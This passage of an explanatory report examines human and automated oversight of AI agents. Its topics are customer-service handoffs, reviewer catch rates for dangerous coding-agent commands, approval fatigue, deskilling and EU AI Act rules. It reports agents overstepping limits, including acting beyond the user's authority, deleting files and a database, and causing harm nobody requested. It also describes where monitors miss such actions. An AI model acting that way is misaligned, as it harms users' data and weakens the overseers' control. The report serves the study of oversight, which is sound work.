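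Most of the extra takeovers would be over-escalations if judged by accuracy. But customers rated the agent's solo chats well below those with staff, so some of the 91 might be happier with a person too. A firm that sets its threshold by the cost of mistakes will leave those chats to the agent, while one that sets it by satisfaction may hand them over and would have to decide how much a higher rating is worth. The Taobao trial lasted only 17 days, too short to show whether low ratings eventually lead to lost customers.

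Randomly varying the sensitivity of the flag would test timing much better than the matched chats do. Some customers would get a person at the first sign of irritation and others only after several signs, and researchers could compare the two groups' ratings and repeat contacts directly.

Who supervises the agents may also affect when a person steps in. Wang and colleagues suggest that staff who only watch agents might notice trouble sooner than staff who also serve their own customers. But dedicated supervisors would spend their days with customers the agent had already frustrated, and could lose skill at ordinary support. The firm would also give up the better ratings that Taobao's mixed role brought to staff's own chats. The researchers don't recommend either arrangement for every firm.

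### What the next person needs to know

*Agentic Metacognition* (2025), which proposes agents that predict their own failures, advises handing customers to a person before they have to ask repeatedly. It also recommends telling customers why they are being transferred and giving staff a readable summary that includes what the agent has already tried. The advice is sensible, but the paper supports it with design principles rather than trials.

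At Taobao, missing information can't easily explain the failed rescues, because the responsible worker could follow the agent's chat from the start. But workers may not have read the chat before taking over. They took around 19 to 21 seconds to reply after taking over, compared with about 15 seconds in chats before the trial, and may have spent some of the extra time catching up.

A summary could save that time, but it can also pass on the agent's misunderstanding. If the agent treats the outage complaint only as a demand for money, its summary may omit that the customer also wants to know when the service will be back. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* notes that Salesforce keeps an escalated email conversation in the same thread with its full history, which at least lets staff check the original words. A firm could test its summaries by counting how often staff ask customers to repeat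 information.

Customers also need to know that a person has arrived. In the study by Zhang and Narayandas, when people who had just struggled with a chatbot got a very quick reply, they suspected they were still talking to a machine. Slower replies improved their mood. But delaying replies on purpose wastes time when other customers are waiting. Zhang and Narayandas also suggest telling customers that AI only offers suggestions to the person they are talking to.

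Staff in that study used slightly fewer suggestions after a chatbot had failed to understand the customer, either because they trusted the AI less or because they expected the customer to object. At Alibaba, staff who used a suggestion usually sent it unedited. A customer who insists on a person may therefore reach one and still get replies written by AI. A law that guarantees a human reply doesn't necessarily prevent this. Whether customers would mind may depend on whether the person can do anything the agent couldn't.

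## Whether human reviewers catch harmful or wrong actions

An approval request prevents a mistake only if the reviewer notices it. The earlier example of a $40 credit and a $4 review assumed that reviewers catch 80% of wrong actions, which gave a threshold of 0.875. Anthropic measured a catch rate of only 13.6% when it tested how well people review a coding agent's commands. At that rate, the threshold falls to about 0.26, and the firm should hardly ever ask for approval.

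### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic published this trial in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic also ran its automated reviewer on the same commands.

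| | Software blocked it | Software allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the commands and the software caught 89%. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the software alone. If each session had contained 50 requests, people would have answered more than 52,000 requests to catch those six.

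The testers also did worse on the commands the software missed, catching 5% of them compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the software's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses, or 14%. Some commands apparently look harmless to both people and models.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the software's catch rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers. Even early in a session, people missed about five out of six dangerous commands, and sending them fewer requests would not fix that. They may not have understood the commands or had much reason to care.

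The setting somewhat supports the second explanation. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a destructive command could not harm anything they valued. A developer with a week's unsaved work would presumably look harder. But people who know they are being evaluated have a reason to be careful, and Anthropic chose commands that it intended to be obvious.

The test may also have favored the software. The automated reviewer compares each command with what the user asked for, and a command inserted from outside is likely to have little to do with the task. An agent's own mistakes usually look like part of the task, and the reviewer had caught 83% of real cases of overreach. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the software blocked harmless commands in the trial, and Willison points out that the software still let 11% of the dangerous ones through. Still, these objections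 can't easily explain the whole gap, because developers who caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did would have caught only 54%.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm meant damage at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where software reviews the actions.

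Users chose their own mode rather than being randomly assigned one, and a cautious engineer may switch to manual approval when the work is dangerous. Manual sessions would then contain more serious accidents even if people were the better reviewers.

The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 10 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.63 manual sessions per 10,000 and 0.72 auto-mode sessions per 10,000. Auto mode would then have the higher overall rate of serious harm, despite its lower percentage among flagged sessions. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates, so the comparison can't show which mode is safer overall.

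Even in manual approval mode, some commands can run without a person seeing them. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody reviewed.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what the script will do. People report accidents but not the requests they answered correctly,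 so these figures don't measure how often review works. They do suggest that approval fatigue causes more harm by leading people to turn off the requests than by making them read carelessly.

### Careful with plans and code, careless with commands

Claude Code's users reject 3% of single actions and 39% of plans. The low rate for actions doesn't by itself prove that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject only 0.1% of them, and only a test with planted errors can distinguish that reviewer from someone who clicks "yes" every time. Plans are easier to judge because users read them in ordinary language before the work starts and know what they wanted.

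Developers report a similar difference in how closely they review code and commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who weren't, perhaps because the heaviest users both hear about more incidents and face more requests. The sample wasn't representative, and the 61% may include developers who skipped close review only for actions that didn't need it. Still, a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so careful code review won't catch it.

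People outside the software industry did much better than Anthropic's testers in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 60% of the overreach and allowed 94% of the actions the task required, taking about eight seconds per decision on average.

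For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Even so, participants blocked only 54% of the overreaching actions.

Many of these approvals weren't mistakes. When each action needed their approval, 88% of people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested step that many travellers would welcome. Only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Yan's figures partly measure what people were willing to accept, whereas people had no good reason to approve Anthropic's planted commands.

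A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked to decide on the overreaching actions, they approved two-thirds. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison with the other groups is less reliable. Still, the result is evidence against treating "ask a person" as the cautious setting.

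### When nobody has said what is allowed

The automated reviewer's 89% also depends heavily on the test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, built a benchmark called AmPermBench to test the reviewer on ambiguous requests. Its 128 tasks involve cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and cleaning up old files or branches. The requests vary in how precisely they name the target, how many things they could cover and how risky the setting is. Claude Code attempted 253 actions that would change something, and auto mode allowed about four in five of those that exceeded the user's authority. Even among the actions it examined, the reviewer missed around 70% of those that exceeded that authority.

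Ji and colleagues emphasize that this is a stress test, in which permitted and forbidden targets are close together, and that the result doesn't contradict the 17% miss rate Anthropic found in real use. A planted command is dangerous whoever runs it, but deleting an old file is harmless if it belongs to the user and serious if it belongs to a colleague, so the reviewer has to know whose files the user meant to delete.

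Often the request didn't contain that information. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the tasks in November with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three automated reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions labeled out of scope in the benchmark. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, although Ji and colleagues had said their labels mechanically applied the limits in each request.

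They then added the missing rules, such as one that let the agent delete only files in the development area that belonged to the user and to one project. On those 132 actions, the miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the reviewers also blocked fewer permitted actions. More capable reviewer models had brought no such improvement. The benchmark used the same rules to grade the answers, so these results are a best case, but they explain most of the difference between AmPermBench's figures and Anthropic's. When the agents repeated the tasks after being given the rules, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 attempts.

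Neither study tested people on these tasks. A user would know if they had meant only their own files, which no software reviewer can know, but they would need to see who owned the files before approving. Stating the limit in the original request takes one sentence and doesn't rely on anyone noticing the problem later.

### Radiologists reading fewer scans

Breast screening offers unusually good evidence on how to use the time of trained, motivated professional reviewers. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each scan. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to this standard screening or to screening in which an AI system scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. One or two radiologists then read the scan, depending on its score.

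Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported these results:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms. Each reading was more than twice as likely to end in a cancer diagnosis.

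Finding more cancers isn't necessarily better, because some grow too slowly to cause harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, a second analysis published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, therefore counted the cancers that screening had missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that screening with AI was not more than 20% worse, the limit the trial had set.

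Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under double reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, as only about 11 fewer women had a cancer that screening missed. Some of the extra cancers might safely have been found at the next round instead, so the saving in radiologists' time is better established than the benefit to patients.

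The MASAI trial supports focusing human attention where the risk is highest, but it didn't test leaving low-risk cases to software, because at least one radiologist read every scan. It also can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from that of marking suspicious areas. And radiologists look for one kind of problem in one kind of image, whereas someone supervising an agent may see a file deletion, then an email, then a payment.

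### When a person makes the software worse

Results across many tasks are less encouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

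The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments, an AI system was right 73% of the time when identifying fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people who saw the AI's answers. When identifying birds in photographs, the AI was right 73% of the time, while people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI.

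These experiments mostly predate current models. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight, notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, but it has returned in newer work. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect experiments involving generative AI, and the October 2026 version covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this too is a correlation between studies.

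In nearly all the experiments in the 2024 analysis, the person saw the AI's answer and made the final decision. An approval process can avoid the resulting loss if either the person or the AI can stop an action and neither can overrule the other's objection. Under that rule, adding a person can't increase the number of dangerous actions that get through, though it can hold up more harmless ones. The combined total of 943 in Anthropic's trial was reached this way. If the person had made the final decision, and had decided as the testers did, 800 of the commands the software blocked would have run. A warning from the software would surely have changed some of those decisions, but people in Yan's second group often overruled correct warnings.

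A human reviewer, like a second model, adds most when their errors fall on different cases from the software's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than people or models alone because their errors differed. Doctors know things about illness that a model may not, but Anthropic's testers had no comparable knowledge of someone else's codebase and caught almost nothing that the software missed.

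### Giving reviewers a real chance of finding an error

Reviewers caught more in studies where bad requests were common:

| Study | Bad requests each person saw | Share people blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One in a whole session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description only | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect shown | 6 of 12 | 76% |

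The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that frequency is the cause. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) comes closer because it compares two readings of the same 758 scans. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists had caught 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. Other radiologists later read the scans as a single batch. Half the scans were from women with cancer, but nobody told the radiologists the proportion. They caught 81% of the cancers but correctly cleared only 67% of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think these readers gradually realised that cancer was common and became quicker to suspect it.

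When the same readers saw an AI system's verdicts six weeks later, they caught 75% of the cancers and cleared 86% of the healthy women. They found 16 more cancers but missed 39 they had caught the first time. This is automation bias in experienced specialists, although the AI's advice also spared many healthy women a false alarm.

A firm can have software screen requests first, so that more of the cases its human reviewers see are bad ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the automated reviewer blocked about 48, eight of them dangerous. A person who reviews only the blocked actions finds a real problem in one of every six, rather than one in 1,000. Reviewing them at 33 seconds each takes about 26 minutes, while reviewing all 10,000 at 16 seconds each would take more than 44 hours.

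But a reviewer who can release blocked actions will release some dangerous ones. Even at the best rates in the study by Hossain and colleagues, the reviewer would release about 34 of the 40 harmless actions and two of the eight dangerous ones. Reviewing blocked actions is therefore mainly a way to recover useful work. To make the system safer, people have to review actions the software would allow. They can't review them all, so the firm has to pick the few where a mistake would do the most damage.

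Reviewers need enough context to recognise a problem in those few requests. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, adding the exact details of the action to a short description cut approvals of unsafe requests by 12 percentage points. Also adding the user's original instructions and a full log roughly doubled that reduction. Participants correctly answered 57% of questions about what was happening when they saw the short description, and 82% when they saw the display of combined effects. However, they found the two fullest displays much more tiring. Each person made only 12 decisions, so the experiment can't show whether they would still read as carefully after a hundred decisions.

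More review time helps only if reviewers have something useful to read. Participants spent 39 seconds on the full log and 33 on the combined effect, but did no better with the log. When harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests, so a clear summary doesn't replace a reviewer who can investigate. A manager who expects 200 approvals an hour allows 18 seconds for each, about as long as participants spent on the short description.

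A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch bad requests by planting harmless test requests that look wrong, as Anthropic did, and counting how many they reject. It should plant them rarely. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that readers may be more vigilant when many of the cases are cancers than they are in routine screening, and a batch of approvals with many planted errors would overstate reviewers' catch rate in the same way. The firm can then put the measured rate into the threshold formula. If it is 5%, a $4 review of a $40 credit prevents at most $2 in losses, so the firm should either improve the review or stop paying for it.

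## Whether less human involvement weakens oversight

People who approve commands one at a time miss most of the dangerous ones, so a firm that drops this step may lose little protection at first. The greater worry is that overseers may later stop paying attention because nothing goes wrong, or lose the skills they would need to take over. The firm may also cut so many staff that nobody is free to step in, or keep an overseer who takes the blame but can't change anything.

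### Attention when little goes wrong

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problems of attention and skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, including watching for failures. Yet even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the watching, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm stops working.

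An automated reviewer for a coding agent is an alarm of this kind, and its users have other work to do. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on how people use automated systems and found that complacency sets in when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Many agent deployments create these conditions. Taobao's workers had about three chats of their own open while they supervised the agent, and some engineers run several coding sessions at once.

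People may also look at a failure without recognising it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden defect. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. This is a problem for oversight that relies on people to step in when needed, because someone who feels sure the work is correct has no reason to.

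There is strong evidence that people's attention fades when they watch for rare events. Someone who answers a thousand harmless requests in a row is also watching for rare events, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in their sessions. The evidence therefore doesn't support having a person approve every action.

### Skill when routine work disappears

Bainbridge also observed that skills deteriorate without use, and that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. An operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation. The automated plants of 1983 still had supervisors who had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have that experience. A support team could face the same problem if its agent handles all the simple billing questions, since new employees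 presumably learn by answering those.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen. Doctors there used it for only some patients. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

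In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) reports that the share of procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure didn't change, and the doctors found cancer in 6 patients before and 8 after.

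This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and this difference makes the drop more striking. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits.

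A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that any effect is temporary. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

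| Doctors | Before AI | While using AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance changed significantly between the start and the end. The inexperienced doctors found more with AI but apparently learned little from it. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error narrowly rules out a fall as large as the Polish one, but not a smaller one.

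Pedersen and colleagues attribute the different results to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. This suggests that any loss of skill may not be permanent, but it is less reassuring about oversight, because a person who supervises an agent uses the software every day and so resembles the Polish doctors more than the Norwegian ones.

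A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), tested doctors during continued use of AI. Half the examination rooms at one centre had AI, and detection in the other rooms didn't decline over three years, though the doctors' growing experience could have hidden some loss of skill. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. It suggests that the software's marks drew doctors towards trivial growths. If so, reviewers who look mainly where software points may miss the worst problems without having lost any skill.

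Budzyń and two co-authors have since described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions. Together, the colonoscopy studies make it reasonable to worry that skills fade, but they don't establish that this happens. They also provide little evidence about judgment in a billing dispute.

### Fewer people to take over

Staff cuts can weaken oversight by removing alert and skilled employees. Gartner's *85% of Service and Support Leaders are Expanding Human Agent Responsibilities* (2026) reports on a survey of 321 customer service leaders in September and October 2025. In response to AI, 31% had laid off frontline staff or planned to by the end of March 2027, and 63% were gradually reducing frontline numbers by not replacing everyone who left. At the same time, 85% were giving frontline staff new tasks, and 75% were moving some into entirely new roles.

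Gartner describes this as redesigning jobs rather than eliminating them, and the figures on layoffs support that. But fewer people are available for oversight whether employees were laid off or left and weren't replaced. The survey also doesn't show how many people remain to handle escalations, or whether those in new roles could return to their old ones.

Cutting staff after an agent takes over their work can weaken a firm's power to stop the agent, long before anyone tries to. Suppose 100 people can each handle 50 customer contacts a day, for a total of 5,000. An agent takes over 80% of the work, and the firm shrinks the team to 20, which is enough for the remaining 1,000 contacts on a normal day. If a faulty update forces the firm to switch the agent off, those 20 people face all 5,000 contacts and can handle only 1,000. A manager who knows this may hesitate to switch the agent off, even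 when it is making mistakes.

People called back at short notice also need time to catch up. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. A support worker who is suddenly handed an outage gets no such preparation.

### Blame without the power to intervene

A firm can keep a person formally in charge but leave them unable to change the outcome. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this arrangement after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

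Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and nothing showed them that a crucial valve was in the wrong position. Managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish sees the same risk in the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, after which the safety driver faced possible manslaughter charges.

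Elish chose these accidents to illustrate the idea, so they show that blame can fall this way but not how often it does. The responses to the coding accidents described earlier were different. Replit's chief executive responded to the deleted database by changing the product, and PocketOS's founder blamed the access arrangements. But in neither case had an employee clicked "approve". When a log records who approved an action, that person is easy to hold responsible, even if the request showed them only the name of a script.

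According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the person named as overseer has real authority only if they can reject the work, ask for evidence, narrow its scope or let it resume. Naming someone without these powers, in the paper's words, "assigns accountability without control". If the agent keeps working while it waits for an answer, later steps may take effect before a rejection arrives. Taobao's workers could take over any chat but had to follow the written procedures, so their authority was also limited.

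### Why fewer interventions could mean stronger oversight

Opponents of constant approval argue that oversight should be judged by how much harm people prevent rather than how often software consults them. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. A person who reviews every action and catches 5% of the dangerous ones will stop an average of 0.5. Now suppose software selects 100 actions for review, including seven of the dangerous ones. If the reviewer spends a minute on each action and catches 40% of the dangerous ones, they will stop an average of 2.8 in under two hours. Even a reviewer who caught only 8% of those seven would stop slightly more than the person who reviewed everything.

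*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends involving people at points where evidence shows they can still change the outcome. Each request should state what is at stake, include a question that can be answered in one line, list the options with a recommendation, and explain why the system can't make the decision itself. Engineers should then have less reason to learn to ignore these requests. Experienced Claude Code users, who approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often, may already work roughly this way.

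The time saved can also go to work that people do better. Customers rated Taobao staff slightly higher on the remaining chats once an agent took the standard ones. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for growths can concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about each finding. They consider this harmful only when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is missing or wrong.

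This argument has two problems. First, easy cases give people a rest as well as practice, and Bainbridge warned that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. An employee who used to handle one furious customer an hour may now handle only furious customers. Second, giving people fewer decisions and better information doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display designed to set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

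*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise an agent while it runs, because reviewers can't reliably catch its errors from its output alone and developers can't test every possible sequence of actions beforehand. This is a good reason not to rely on inspecting finished work, especially when an action is irreversible. A few well-placed checkpoints during the task would address this concern without requiring people to approve every step.

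The case for fewer interventions is therefore a convincing criticism of blanket approval. It doesn't justify cutting staff or practice, because the benefits depend on people having the time and ability to carry out the remaining interventions.

### What European law requires of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets out what human oversight should make possible, but it applies only to high-risk systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in the law's Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether someone can get a loan. Article 14 would not normally cover an agent that handles refunds.

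Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
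- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. That addresses Elish's concern, at least on paper, because an employee who isn't allowed to overrule the system lacks the required authority.

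For most systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Having software review an agent's actions while people monitor could therefore comply, as long as someone is able to intervene. It would be hard to argue that an agent complies if it takes irreversible actions while its only overseer is asleep.

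The approval rate alone can't show whether a person who approves nearly everything satisfies the article, because even a perfect overseer approves nearly everything when the system is rarely wrong. The article concerns what overseers are able to do, and it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. A firm could argue that training its overseer on automation bias and providing an override button is enough.

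That reading gives too little weight to the word "effectively". An overseer who sees only a one-line summary and has a few seconds for each case can't monitor for faults or interpret the output, whatever controls the screen offers. If the overseer also misses most planted errors, the firm has evidence that its oversight isn't effective. A high approval rate should be acceptable if overseers catch a good share of planted errors, but not if they catch only 5%. The text still leaves room for dispute, and it is much easier to document that overseers know about automation bias than that they resist it.

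Regulators won't have to decide soon, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the stated reason was that the technical standards and the bodies that certify systems weren't ready. The guide lists no change to Article 14 itself. The regulation did weaken a general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they must take measures to support that understanding. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that Annex III systems on the market before the new date are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A firm that sells a loan-assessment agent in November 2027 and leaves it largely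 unchanged could therefore avoid Article 14 for years.

### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

The planted errors that measure reviewers' catch rates can also keep reviewers alert. At many airports, baggage-screening software adds images of weapons and other threats to X-rays of real bags and immediately tells screeners if they miss one. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback they almost never get from real bags.

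*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measurement for AI developers' own research, where software already does most of the reviewing. Each company would track how reliably it catches problems in its agents' work, counting gaps in the software's coverage as well as mistakes by software and people. A low score for the human reviewers would mean that the company had given more of the review to AI and had also lost some of its ability to return that work to people.

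Errors planted to test reviewers need to vary in difficulty. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and disputed 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but 29% of the smallest, so a firm that plants only large errors will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

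Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to make a system fail more often just to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers immediately that an error was planted should reduce this loss of trust, since they can then distinguish the tests from the agent's own record. The firm should also be slow to judge individual reviewers, because someone who catches five of ten planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

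### Rotating between supervising and doing

Regular hands-on work can restore attention, at least for a while. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. Everyone was poor at noticing the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some participants then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes. After the automation took over again, they noticed significantly more of its failures than people who had never had a turn. Giving everyone a turn worked about as well as giving one only to those who had been doing badly. The experiment lasted 90 minutes, so the improvement might not last a full working day.

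There is less evidence that rotation preserves skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. She cautioned that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so simulator training should cover general strategies. In their letter, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. These proposals are sensible, but the colonoscopy studies didn't test them.

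A support team can get some of this practice from the random audits it should be doing anyway, because auditors who work out their own answers are handling routine cases by hand. If 20 people share 80 audits a day, each does four. The same audits provide an estimate of the agent's error rate and help keep skills from fading. New employees should get a good share of them, because they have the least experience and benefit most from the practice.

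### Keeping enough staff

The argument for a minimum number of staff is based more on arithmetic than on trials. In the earlier example, 20 people could handle the contacts the agent left on a normal day. If 30% of all 5,000 contacts can't wait until tomorrow, the firm needs 30 people on a day when the agent is off. The extra ten can handle 500 contacts a day, which at $4 a contact costs $2,000. If the agent fails one day in 100, the firm spends $200,000 on extra staff for each day it fails, or $400 for each additional urgent customer served.

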